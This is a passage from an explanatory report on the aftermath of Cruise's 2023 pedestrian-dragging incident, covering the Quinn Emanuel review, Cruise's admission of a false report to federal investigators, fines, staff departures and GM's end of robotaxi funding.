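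Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had commissioned to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission is a good reason to be cautious about Quinn Emanuel's more favourable conclusions.

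### What became of the company

Vogt resigned, and by January 2024 eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the regulatory briefings had left. Cruise also cut 24% of its workforce, and Fortune (2024) reported that GM had scaled back its ambitions for self-driving cars. Koopman argues that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason it had to shut down its operations.

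NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). In the criminal case, Cruise was fined $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise also had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports (Courthouse News, *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*). In December 2024, GM announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and combine Cruise's technical team with its own driver-assistance engineers.
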